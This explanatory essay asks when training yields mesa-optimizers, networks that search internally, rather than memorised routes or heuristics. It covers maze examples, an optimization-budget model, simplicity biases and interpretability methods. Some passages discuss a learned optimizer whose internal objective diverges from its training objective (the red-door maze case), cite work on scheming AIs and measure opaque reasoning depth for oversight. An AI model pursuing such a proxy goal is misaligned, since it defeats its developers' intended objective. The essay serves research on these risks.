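# When gradient descent produces learned optimizers rather than memorised or heuristic solutions

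## Learned optimizers, heuristics and memorised solutions

A learned optimizer is a trained neural network that solves its task by searching. While it runs, it represents several options, scores them against some internal criterion, and uses the scores to pick one. Chess programs have worked this way for decades, but there a programmer wrote the search. In a learned optimizer nobody wrote it: training produced it, perhaps without anyone intending it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the question its current form: when does training produce such a network, rather than one that stores answers or applies rules of thumb? They also coined the name most papers use, *mesa-optimizer*, from what they give as the Greek for "below". (Some machine-learning researchers use "learned optimizer" for a network deliberately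 trained to replace gradient descent. That is a different subject.)

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, which are controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are usually set by gradient descent. This method runs the network on training examples and computes a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process, often millions of times. In its basic form, the loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples get the same loss, even if one searches for the answers and the other has memorised them.

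Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add whole numbers modulo 59, which is like arithmetic on a clock with 59 hours. The two networks they examined most closely both arranged the numbers around circles. One then used an algorithm they called Clock, which adds the two angles. This requires multiplying features of the first number by features of the second. The other used an algorithm they called Pizza, which averages the two points and reads the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. Both algorithms solve the task, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them, but finer details of the networks' behaviour do. For example, a Pizza network is less confident when the two numbers sit on opposite sides of a circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre,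 where all the slices meet.

How much the two algorithms differ is debatable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined networks of both kinds and found that they share one abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem (a way of recovering a number from its remainders). Both descriptions can be right, at different levels of detail. This makes it hard to say flatly that a network does or doesn't search.

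### One maze, three solutions

Suppose we train a network on a single maze whose entrance and exit are both on the outer wall. The network gets a picture of the walls and outputs moves, and the training score rewards reaching the exit, however long the route.

A memorised solution stores the route. The weights hold something equivalent to "left, left, straight on, right", and at run time the network reads out the next step without using the picture of the walls. The extreme case is a tabular model, which learns the output for each input separately. According to Hubinger and colleagues, such a model will never be an optimizer.

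A heuristic maps features of the input to an output without comparing alternatives. A familiar heuristic for mazes is to keep one hand on the wall. A network following this rule needs only the nearest walls and its current heading at each step. It will go into dead ends and back out, but if it enters through the outer wall, it will always reach an exit on the outer wall.

A search compares routes through the maze. Breadth-first search, for example, labels the entrance 0, the open cells next to it 1, the unlabelled open cells next to those 2, and so on until it labels the exit. Walking back from the exit, moving to an adjacent cell with a lower number at each step, traces a shortest route in reverse.

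All three get full marks in training. Changes to the maze pull them apart.

| Solution | What the weights hold | A new wall blocks the old route, another stays open | The exit moves to a free-standing room in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | The turns for this maze | Fails | Fails |
| Heuristic | A rule about the nearest wall | Reaches the exit | Fails: follows the outer walls back to the entrance |
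| Search | A procedure for comparing routes | Reaches the exit | Reaches the exit |

Dead-end filling does not fit the table as neatly. It blocks off every dead end, then every new dead end this creates, until none remain. It never compares routes, yet in a maze without loops it leaves exactly the route that breadth-first search finds. The two methods' results can differ only in a maze with loops, where dead-end filling can leave several routes open.

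### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an "objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". A system can perform well without meeting this definition. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched among possible caps, but the cap itself runs no search.

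When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, there are two optimizers. The base optimizer, usually gradient descent, searches over weights, while the network searches over outputs or plans. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. Each optimizer has its own objective, which is why AI safety researchers care about the subject. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the two objectives only have to agree on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training mazes in which every door is red. A network that searches for a way to the door and one that searches for a way to something red do equally well in these mazes, but not in mazes where the doors are blue.

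In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski suggested that the definition might be too narrow, because it covers only selection, one of two processes that people call optimization. A selection process produces a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, and then produces others, and only the final output matters. The other process is control. A heat-seeking missile is a controller because it takes a single path through the world, corrects its course using its sensors, and cannot go back to try another path. A thermostat is also a controller, and so is a plant, although a plant is far more complicated and has no apparent target written down inside it. Some missiles track their target with a simple model of the world and compute their course from a formula. Such a missile has an objective and a model, but it does not compare options, so it is not an optimizer under the 2019 definition.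 A chess program combines both processes, since it controls the course of a game, in which every move is final, by selecting among moves that it examines internally.

In a later essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argued outright for the broad sense, using "mesa-controller" for any trained system that steers effectively towards an objective, including by thermostat-like corrections or memorised strategies. Demski argued that a searching network and a non-searching one are equally worrying if they are equally effective at something harmful, and that nobody can say where search stops. The essay lays out a continuum from brute-force search to search guided by heuristics, methods like Newton's (which iterate but exploit the structure of the problem), calculus (which goes straight to the answer), decision trees and finally lookup tables.

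Richard Ngo objected that the broad definition includes every highly competent policy. Demski responded by excluding systems that are "totally myopic", but didn't settle what that means. For people concerned about harm, the broad definition seems reasonable only if its critics and defenders accept that it explains little about how a system works.

The broad sense suits concerns about harm, but it is of little use for asking when training produces search, because both the wall-follower and the stored list of turns qualify under it. That question is meaningful only under the narrow sense.

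The narrow sense also covers too much. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay about search in transformers (the type of network behind large language models), notes that an attention layer might technically qualify because it scans many inputs and reweights them. An image classifier scores every label and outputs the one with the highest score, yet Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers do not in general optimize. They concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. A stricter reading requires the network to work out and evaluate candidates with some content, such as routes or sequences of moves, before it produces an output.

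Searching over actions also differs from fitting a model to examples in the input. For instance, a network might be given a dozen points that lie near a line and asked to predict the height at a new horizontal position. Its weights are fixed, so it has to get the slope from the examples, which is a case of in-context learning. It might do this by improving a guess step by step. That would be optimization, because it would search over candidate lines to reduce prediction error, but it wouldn't compare actions or their consequences. The task doesn't require a search either, since a standard formula gives the best-fitting line directly. Demski uses a separate category, "mesa-learning", for learning algorithms that arise inside a network, whether or not they involve search.

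### Mixtures, and how to look inside

A real network may fit more than one row of the table. A chess network, for example, could store openings, judge quiet positions by rule, and look a few moves ahead in sharp ones. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares today's networks to a grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation. The essay predicts a messy stack of heuristics with pieces of search in it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) cites a related mixture in a network trained on the board game Othello, which has an internal model of the board but still relies on various brittle heuristics.

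Good performance does not show which mechanism a system uses. Hubinger, interviewed on the podcast AXRP, gave the example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. He guessed that it ran mostly on heuristics that gradient descent had selected because they win, although it looked as if it was trying to win. Tests on unfamiliar inputs help, as they do in the maze, but dead-end filling would pass every test on mazes without loops.

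So researchers look inside the network, often with a probe. This is a small model, often a logistic regression, that they train to read one property from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) ranks probes among the most widely used tools in the field. If a probe can recover each cell's distance from the entrance, the activations contain that information, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that the network may not use it. The probe may also be detecting a different property. *Searching for Search* (2022) notes that a probe for king safety in a chess network could be picking up the number of pieces on the board.

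A probe can provide evidence that a network computes by search, but not that the search determines its output. A causal intervention can test this by changing the activations and checking the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes activation patching, in which researchers run a network on a clean input and a corrupted one, then copy a chosen activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If this restores the clean output, that activation carried the information that made the outputs differ. In the maze, researchers could alter the distance labels so that another route appears shortest. If the network's moves change to match, the search determines them, but if they stay the same, the network may compute distances and still follow the wall rule.

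*Agentic Large Language Models* credits patching with "definitive causal claims", which is too strong. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) reports the more careful view that patching shows a causal contribution in one setup and does not explain the whole algorithm. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists assumptions that such studies often leave unstated, including that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the most serious problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They studied networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation, and several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Negative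 results are also weak evidence, since a failed probe may only mean that the network stores its candidates in a different format.

### Inductive bias, description length and serial depth

When several solutions fit the data equally well, a training process's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions over others, determines which one it finds. This bias can come from an explicit penalty, such as one on large weights, or from the architecture. The modular-addition networks show the effect of architecture. Pizza needs only an absolute value, which ordinary layers supply easily, while Clock needs multiplication, which attention can supply. When Zhong and colleagues held a network's attention constant, it learned Pizza, while the network with normal attention learned Clock.

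Description length is the number of bits it takes to write a program down in a fixed language. A stored route of 300 turns, each left, right or straight on, takes about 475 bits (300 times the base-2 logarithm of 3), and a route twice as long takes twice as many. A breadth-first search program stays the same length however large the maze, and so does the hand-on-wall rule. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a bias towards short descriptions favours search, though how strongly gradient descent has this bias is a separate question. A huge network can carry out a very simple rule, so the number of weights in a network is not the description length of its solution.

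Serial depth is the number of computation steps a network can perform one after another before it must answer. It differs from total computation because a network can perform many steps in parallel. For example, plain breadth-first search of a maze has to finish one ring of cells before it starts the next, so reaching an exit forty cells away takes forty rounds, however many cells each round handles at once.

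A transformer sends its input through a fixed stack of layers, but it can perform more steps in sequence by writing out its reasoning, since each word it produces becomes input for the next pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) therefore measures the longest run of steps between points where a person can read an intermediate result. This opaque serial depth is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts it at no more than 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B, a Google language model, on a sequence of 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That figure counts individual operations along the longest path through the network, and each layer contributes many, so it doesn't estimate how many moves ahead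 the model could look.

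## The argument from varied tasks

A network trained on a single maze can memorise the route, but one trained on a million different mazes would have to memorise a million routes or learn one procedure that finds a route through any of them. Hubinger and colleagues turned this intuition into a small mathematical model, which predicts that the more varied the training tasks are, the more of the work the trained network will do by searching at run time.

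### The optimization budget

The model measures optimization power in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates. Narrowing all possible policies (rules for acting) down to the best 1 in 1,024 takes ten bits. Hubinger and colleagues assume that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. Gradient descent can apply these bits in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can apply them at run time by searching for a good action.

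The model has four quantities:

- P is the total optimization power of training, in bits, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- N is the number of instances in the environment, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- x is the optimization power, in bits, that the network itself applies to each instance at run time.
- f(x) is the part of P that it takes to produce a network capable of x bits of search.

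The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning. Since no two instances share a policy, tuning for one does nothing for the others, and each instance gets only (P − f(x))/N. Search escapes this division because the network runs it on whichever instance it currently faces, so every instance gets the full x. The total for each instance is therefore

(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training selects the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no greater than P.

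Raising x slightly increases the second term and decreases the first. The slope f′(x) is the number of bits needed for the next bit of search, so the net gain per extra bit of search is 1 − f′(x)/N. This is positive while f′(x) is below N and negative once it is above, so the best x satisfies f′(x) = N. One more bit of tuning for every instance takes N bits, so one more bit of search is the better use of bits as long as it takes fewer than that. The condition f′(x) = N gives a maximum only if each bit of search takes more bits than the last. If every bit of search takes the same number of bits, c, it is best to do no search when N is below c and to put all the bits into search when N is above it.

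Suppose, purely as an illustration, that P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². Then f′(x) = 2x, and the best x is N/2.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Cost of search | Tuning per instance | Total with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

At 20 instances, search hardly changes the total. At 200, it doubles the total and takes up the whole budget, so x, the amount spent on search, can't rise further. Beyond 200 instances, the total with search therefore stays at 100, while the total without search keeps falling.

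In this example a little search helps even when there is only one instance, because the first fraction of a bit requires almost nothing. That is unrealistic, since half a search algorithm is probably useless. So suppose that any search requires a fixed amount F in addition to x². If the network searches, the best x is still N/2, and the total is P/N + N/4 − F/N. Without search the total is P/N. Search therefore helps only when N/4 > F/N, that is, when N² > 4F. With F = 2,500 the threshold is N = 100, where the best network jumps from no search to about 50 bits of it.

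Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, found a similar jump. They trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on a game with two slot machines. One machine always paid nothing. The other's average payout varied from game to game around −1, so it was usually the worse choice but sometimes the better one. The best strategy was either to try the uncertain machine for a while and then commit to the better one, or never to touch it. This depended on how much the games varied, how noisy single payouts were and how long a game lasted, with a sharp boundary between the two strategies. The trained networks mostly followed the optimal strategy. But just on the side of the boundary where exploring was optimal, 1,000 networks with different random starting weights split into two groups, one of which never explored.

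That split is evidence against the model's assumption that training selects the best x. The networks were also learning about a payout rather than comparing plans. The same is true of the transformers in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which moved from memorising to generalising as task variety increased.

### Chess, tic-tac-toe and shared structure

The model's conclusion depends largely on the assumption that every instance needs its own policy. Hubinger and colleagues concede that N is vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. If 200 mazes fall into 20 families, and each family needs only one heuristic, then N is effectively 20. In the example above, search would then add 5 bits instead of 50.

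The 2019 paper used tic-tac-toe as an example of a task with a lot of shared structure, since a few simple rules give perfect play and search adds nothing. It used chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) as examples of tasks with little shared structure. The best programs for these games relied on tree search written by programmers, and the paper argued that a trained network without such search would plausibly have to learn something similar to play chess well.

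Chess has since turned out to have more exploitable structure than that suggests. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used positions from 10 million games to train transformers to predict the win probability that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, assigned to each legal move. Almost every new game reaches positions that are not in the training data, so memorisation can't explain good play. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. (A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score about ten points in eleven games.) The network had no programmed search beyond scoring each legal move and taking the best. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) removed that step too, with a network that picks a move in a single pass. It rated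 2374 in a tournament where the Ruoss network rated 2299.

The gap between 2895 and 2299 for the same network shows how much these ratings depend on the opponents. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer to call such networks master strength rather than grandmaster strength, and note that nobody has evaluated one at classical time controls. The strongest engines still use search. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Stockfish rated 2711 at the settings that produced the training data.

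So the 2019 claim, at least as a claim about programmed search, holds for the very best play but fails for play at the level of strong humans. Whether such networks have learned to look ahead internally is a separate question. Training also still depended on programmed search, because Stockfish, a conventional engine, had labelled the moves beforehand, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days of it running on its own.

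A game can be designed to have no structure to exploit. For example, two players start from a random string of characters and take turns adding an A or a B, and a cryptographic hash function scrambles the string after each turn. The first bit after ten turns decides the winner. A player can't tell who is ahead by looking at the string, so there is no obvious alternative to working through as many as 1,024 continuations. Few tasks that people care about are this unstructured or as simple as tic-tac-toe.

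### The cost and size of run-time search

The model also treats f as independent of N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment, though they grant that the independence won't be complete. This is plausible for brute-force search. Efficient search, however, needs knowledge of the domain, such as which options are worth considering, and that knowledge is probably harder to learn when the instances are more varied. Suppose f grows in proportion to N, say f = Nx²/20. Dividing by N gives x²/20 for any N, so the best x is always 10, search always adds 5 bits, and more variety would not produce more search.

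The 2019 paper notes that run-time computation also limits x. Ten bits take about a thousand tries by blind search, and twenty take about a million. If the network in the first example could manage only ten bits, its total at N = 200 would be 59.5 rather than 100. Guided search does much better, but its returns also diminish. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rating of 1,658 for its network alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

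Finally, the two kinds of bits may not add. If tuning has already taught a network to avoid dead ends, a search that discards routes through them repeats the same work. The best measurement of the trade-off between training and search comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex using AlphaZero, which combines a network with programmed tree search. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search during play.

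This supports the model's central idea that training and run-time search can substitute for each other. Jones also explains the difference between them as the model does, since search during play has to deal with only one position, while training has to deal with the whole range. But in Jones's results, multiplying one kind of computation makes up for dividing the other, whereas the model adds up bits of optimization. Playing strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation, until it neared perfect play. Elo points aren't bits, but this makes it doubtful that doubling the training steps doubles the useful optimization.

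### Search needs accurate judgement

A more basic objection is that search generalises only if the network can accurately identify the available actions, predict their outcomes, and evaluate those outcomes. But in the model, search contributes x bits on every instance, including ones unlike anything in training, where the network is least reliable at all three.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tested this with MuZero, a system that learns to predict the results of its actions and plans with a programmed tree search. The experimenters trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a toy version of Ms. Pac-Man, then put them in new mazes. When the agents planned with their learned predictions, extra search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, after which performance fell sharply. Planning with a perfect simulator helped more, especially for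 agents that had seen few mazes, but scores still levelled off far below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved.

When the experimenters replaced MuZero's guided search with breadth-first search, performance collapsed even with the perfect simulator, so poor predictions were not the only problem. Breadth-first search examines moves that the agent would rarely choose, and the agent probably evaluated their outcomes poorly. A learned search would need similarly good guidance, which is another reason to think that f depends on N.

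More search can also make a plan worse when the predictions guiding it are inaccurate. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a planner that repeatedly adjusts a simulated robot's actions to bring its predicted position closer to a goal, and measured the real error by carrying out the plans. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 adjustments but was back up to 23.4 after 90, although the predicted error had kept falling. The planner had found actions that scored well because of mistakes in the predictions.

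The same predictions were still useful for comparing ordinary plans. The system picked the best of eight action sequences recorded in training 27% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. It did no better than chance when the planner had already optimized all eight plans. The early bits of search therefore found better plans, but many of the later ones did not. In both studies, programmers wrote the search and the system learned only the judgement. A network that had to learn both would presumably face the same problem.

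Variety may nevertheless supply one of the three ingredients. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. Suppose an agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on sequences of up to n sub-goals. One can then estimate the probability p of any transition between states from the agent's choices alone, to within √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With δ = 0.1 and n = 51, a probability of one half can be estimated to within about 0.11.

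The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals and inferring from each choice which one it is more likely to achieve. It covers only environments that the agent can observe fully, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observability and stochasticity. The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, since they can behave optimally without a world model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Varied long-range goals therefore force a network to learn what a search would need, but the network may not actually search.

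### Evolution as a precedent

Hubinger and colleagues also argue from biology that evolution had to spread its optimization over a vast range of situations, so the policies plants evolved had to be simple. Animals with nervous systems can use immediate information to do some optimizing of their own, and humans can find good policies in environments they did not evolve in. They present this as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but caution in footnotes that it won't survive intense scrutiny.

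Evolution shows that an optimizer that does not plan can produce creatures that plan. It is weaker evidence that varied environments favor planning, because plants have thrived without brains in the same changing world as animals.

The timing of the variation matters too. According to *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (2020), ecologists expect learning to guide behaviour when the environment changes noticeably between generations but slowly within one. Lange and Sprekeler's slot machines show why the time available for learning matters. When a game was too short for a network to find out which machine was better and then benefit from knowing, a fixed policy was best, however useful the knowledge would have been. The budget model has no term for the time this takes, because it assumes a network can direct all of its search at the right instance from the start.

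### Restricting tasks and modelling people

If varied tasks make learned search more likely, restricting the tasks should make it less likely. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) therefore suggests building many specialised AI services rather than one general system. Language model developers have instead trained single models on a very wide range of tasks.

One reason is that variety helps performance. *Forge* (2026) describes training language models on hard optimization problems. Models trained on ten kinds of problem scored 53.6 on unfamiliar tasks, against 53.0 for models trained on three, although they had less than a third as much data for each kind. This difference is small and suggests that restriction would have lowered performance only slightly in this case, although *Forge* presents the result as striking. A narrow task can also contain many instances. A system that only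 played chess would still face new positions in almost every game. Restriction lowers N only if it reduces the number of different policies that the network needs.

The remaining condition is that the network must predict human behaviour. Humans often plan, so the network may have to reason about planning, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could reuse the same machinery to plan for itself. The argument applies most directly to language models, which learn largely from text that people wrote. However, it combines two possibilities. The network might represent a person's planning only as information for its prediction, so that the search serves the person's simulated goals, or it might come to reason as a person does, with goals of its own. Only in the second case would the network as a whole be a planner, as the argument requires.

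Chess offers a limited test, because researchers have trained networks to predict the moves of human players at different levels. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a 355-million-parameter network that matched the human move 55.7% of the time without search. Adding programmed search raised this only to 55.9%, and the improvement came among players rated 2300 and above. Search improved playing strength much more. Against opponents rated around 2500, Allie performed at a rating of 2136 without search and 2528 with a search that ran longer where a human would think longer.

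The researchers took this as evidence that search is crucial for modelling experts. Monroe and colleagues have since weakened that conclusion. Their Maia-3 network, with 79 million parameters and no programmed search, matches 57.1% of moves on the same test positions, and its lead over earlier systems grows with the players' ratings. Both results come from blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game and can calculate little. Predicting the moves of players who have an hour to think would be a fairer test of whether modelling a planner requires planning.

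## The argument from simplicity

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument, unlike the argument from varied tasks, could apply even when there is only one task. They argue that when a task requires a very complicated policy, training will tend to find a compressed version of that policy, because training generally favours simple networks over complicated ones that perform equally well. A search procedure with a criterion for scoring options is one such version, because the network stores only how to work out what to do, rather than what to do in each situation. If the network can also identify the important features of its surroundings at run time, it needs less built-in knowledge about them.

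Chess shows how much shorter a program can be than a table of its moves. A basic chess program takes a few pages of code, while a table with a move for every legal position would be too big for any computer to store. Hubinger and colleagues expect this advantage to be greatest in tasks like chess, where the details vary enormously but one high-level strategy always works. They expect little benefit for a classifier trained on random noise, because noise has no pattern to compress.

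In their most striking example, a network is trained on a single maze. If a search program takes 2,000 bits, a route stored at about 1.58 bits per turn is longer than the program once the route has more than about 1,260 turns. Training that selected strongly enough for short programs might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it had seen only one.

However, the hand-on-wall rule is probably shorter than search, and it does not compare options. Where the rule works, the same pressure would favour it over search. Where it fails, a patched version might work. Suppose the rule takes 500 bits, and each exception, such as an instruction to let go of the wall at a certain junction, takes another 20. With 74 exceptions, the rule takes 1,980 bits, which is still less than the 2,000-bit search. Compression is therefore a good argument against memorising a long route, but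 a much weaker argument for search over heuristics.

Some proponents go further and treat compression as the main reason to expect search inside trained networks. They think one search procedure with a simple objective is so much more compact than a large collection of situation-specific rules that training is very unlikely to produce the rules. On this view, a network will have a few general routines, perhaps only one, that take in a goal and work out how to reach it. These routines may rely heavily on learned shortcuts and stored solutions to common subproblems, which makes the prediction more plausible but moves it away from search in the narrow sense. Compactness also doesn't imply a single fixed objective, because a short rule could generate a different goal for each situation. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* points out that search also uses computation, which is limited.

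### Four meanings of "simple"

In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are "often problematically vague", both about what simplicity is and about how training selects for it. At least four meanings are in use:

- A short program, meaning that the network's algorithm has a low description length.
- A large volume in weight space. This is the share of all possible weight settings that produce the solution. If a solution uses few weights, the others can take almost any value, so its share is large.
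- A low weight norm. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Many training processes include weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero.
- A smooth or low-complexity function. This concerns only the outputs: how little they change when the input changes, or how well a list of them compresses.

The first meaning of simplicity, program length, depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for breadth-first search, specifying search takes only a few bits. Computer scientists often ignore this dependence because switching languages changes lengths by at most a constant, but Carlsmith doubts that the constant can always be ignored. It could easily be larger than the difference in length between a search procedure and a set of heuristics.

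*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several more definitions of simplicity, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes, and finds no consensus among researchers. Paren expects the measures to agree closely in practice, except on carefully constructed functions. But they can differ on how simple search is.

Suppose a network must choose the first move in a maze whose exit is up to forty steps away. It could run forty rounds of breadth-first search, or apply sixty rules about nearby walls in parallel. Written as programs, the search takes 2,000 bits and each rule takes 50. An ordinary feedforward network uses each weight once per pass, so every round of search needs its own copy of the weights. Suppose each round needs 100 weights of size 1, while each rule needs 20 weights of size 2 because it has to switch on and off sharply.

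| Meaning of "simple" | Search | Sixty rules | Which is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short program | 2,000 bits | 3,000 bits | Search |
| Large volume | Uses 4,000 weights | Uses 1,200 weights | Rules |
| Low weight norm | √(4,000 × 1²) ≈ 63 | √(1,200 × 2²) ≈ 69 | Search |
| Smooth function | A distant wall can change the move | Only nearby walls can change the move | Rules |

These numbers are invented, and a different architecture would change them. A recurrent network, which reuses the same weights at every step, would need only 100 weights for the search, so search would also have the larger volume.

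The meanings also differ in how much pressure they imply. Carlsmith's most compelling reason for expecting simplicity, in his view, is that an algorithm with fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work, which improves performance. In a network with a trillion weights, this pressure could be tiny, since the two solutions differ by only 2,800 weights, or about three billionths of the total. But if each weight in use halves a solution's volume, the same difference makes the rules' volume 2^2,800 times as large. The strength of the pressure therefore depends heavily on whether training finds solutions in proportion to their volume.

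### What random networks compute

One way to study volume is to set a network's weights at random, without training, and see which function it computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) did this with a small network that had seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs can take 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38). Some functions came up again and again, although the same one would almost never come up twice if all were equally likely. These frequent functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which means their strings contain many repeated patterns and compress well.

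Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, explained why the strength of the bias toward simple functions matters. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit its data would nearly always pick a complicated one. But in ordinary networks, the probability of any one function falls roughly as 2^−K. The two effects cancel, so the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity.

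They then weakened the bias by widening the spread of the initial weights in a type of network that allows this. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse when the correct function was simple, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average one in these networks. A learner with no bias did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the bias helps networks generalise, at least on such small problems.

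Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent arrives at a given function with roughly the same probability as drawing random weights until a network fits the data. *Neural Redshift* (2024) likewise argues that gradient descent may help with generalisation but does not seem necessary for it, and cites language models with random weights that already favour low-complexity sequences.

More recent work gives gradient descent a larger role. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions with different amounts of data. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how well a typical network that fits the training data perfectly does on new data, and compared this with networks trained by gradient descent. With 30 images of handwritten digits, the typical fitting network classified 28.5% of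 new images correctly, while gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap generally shrank with more data across three architectures and two datasets, though it never closed. Volume therefore explains a good deal, but gradient descent adds a preference of its own. (The networks were small and each weight could take only two values, so the figures may not carry over to large models.)

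These results show a bias towards simple functions, which doesn't determine whether a network computes them by search or by some other mechanism. If a search and a huge lookup table give the same outputs, they are the same function, and that function's probability counts the weight settings that implement either one.

The argument can also be circular. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, so every predictor has some simplicity bias. Carlsmith similarly objects to "trivial simplicity", which means calling a hypothesis simple just because it is probable. The random-network experiments avoid this problem by measuring complexity separately from probability, with a compression method.

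Some theorists are trying to connect volume with program length. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) discusses the local learning coefficient, a measure of how volume behaves near a solution, which can be read as an effective number of parameters. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derived a bound on the errors of an idealised learner that links volume with program length and covers inputs unlike the training data. But any such link depends on how efficiently a network can carry out a given program, and some short programs need enormous networks.

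### Short programs that training misses

Parity can be computed by a short program, but it is hard for networks to learn. The input is a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset is odd or even. If the string has 20 bits and the subset has 10, there are 184,756 possible subsets, so describing the function takes only about 18 bits to specify the subset, plus a short program for counting. Yet parity is about as far from smooth as a function can be, since flipping any bit in the subset flips the answer.

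Paren trained transformers and simpler feedforward networks on parity problems of various lengths. The feedforward networks did worse on longer strings but improved steadily with more data. Transformers handled noisy labels better but had difficulty with long parities even with a lot of data and training. The two kinds of network differed in size and training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. Still, neither simply found the shortest program that fits the data.

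Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, tested whether gradient descent would preserve a short program that a network already implemented. They took recurrent networks that solved small language tasks almost perfectly, such as predicting strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and continued training them by gradient descent, with or without a penalty on large weights. In every case, the network drifted away from the original solution and did slightly worse on new strings. For balanced brackets, the loss rose from 0.8% above the theoretical optimum to 1.0% with no penalty, and to 4.4% or 5.0% with the two penalties.

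The weights' description length grew much more, from 148 bits to about 5,000 for balanced brackets. This exaggerates the change because the encoding writes each weight as a fraction, so almost any small adjustment makes it longer. For example, 0.1 is 1/10, but 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000. Still, a low weight norm is different from a short program, because a small weight can hold a lot of information in its digits.

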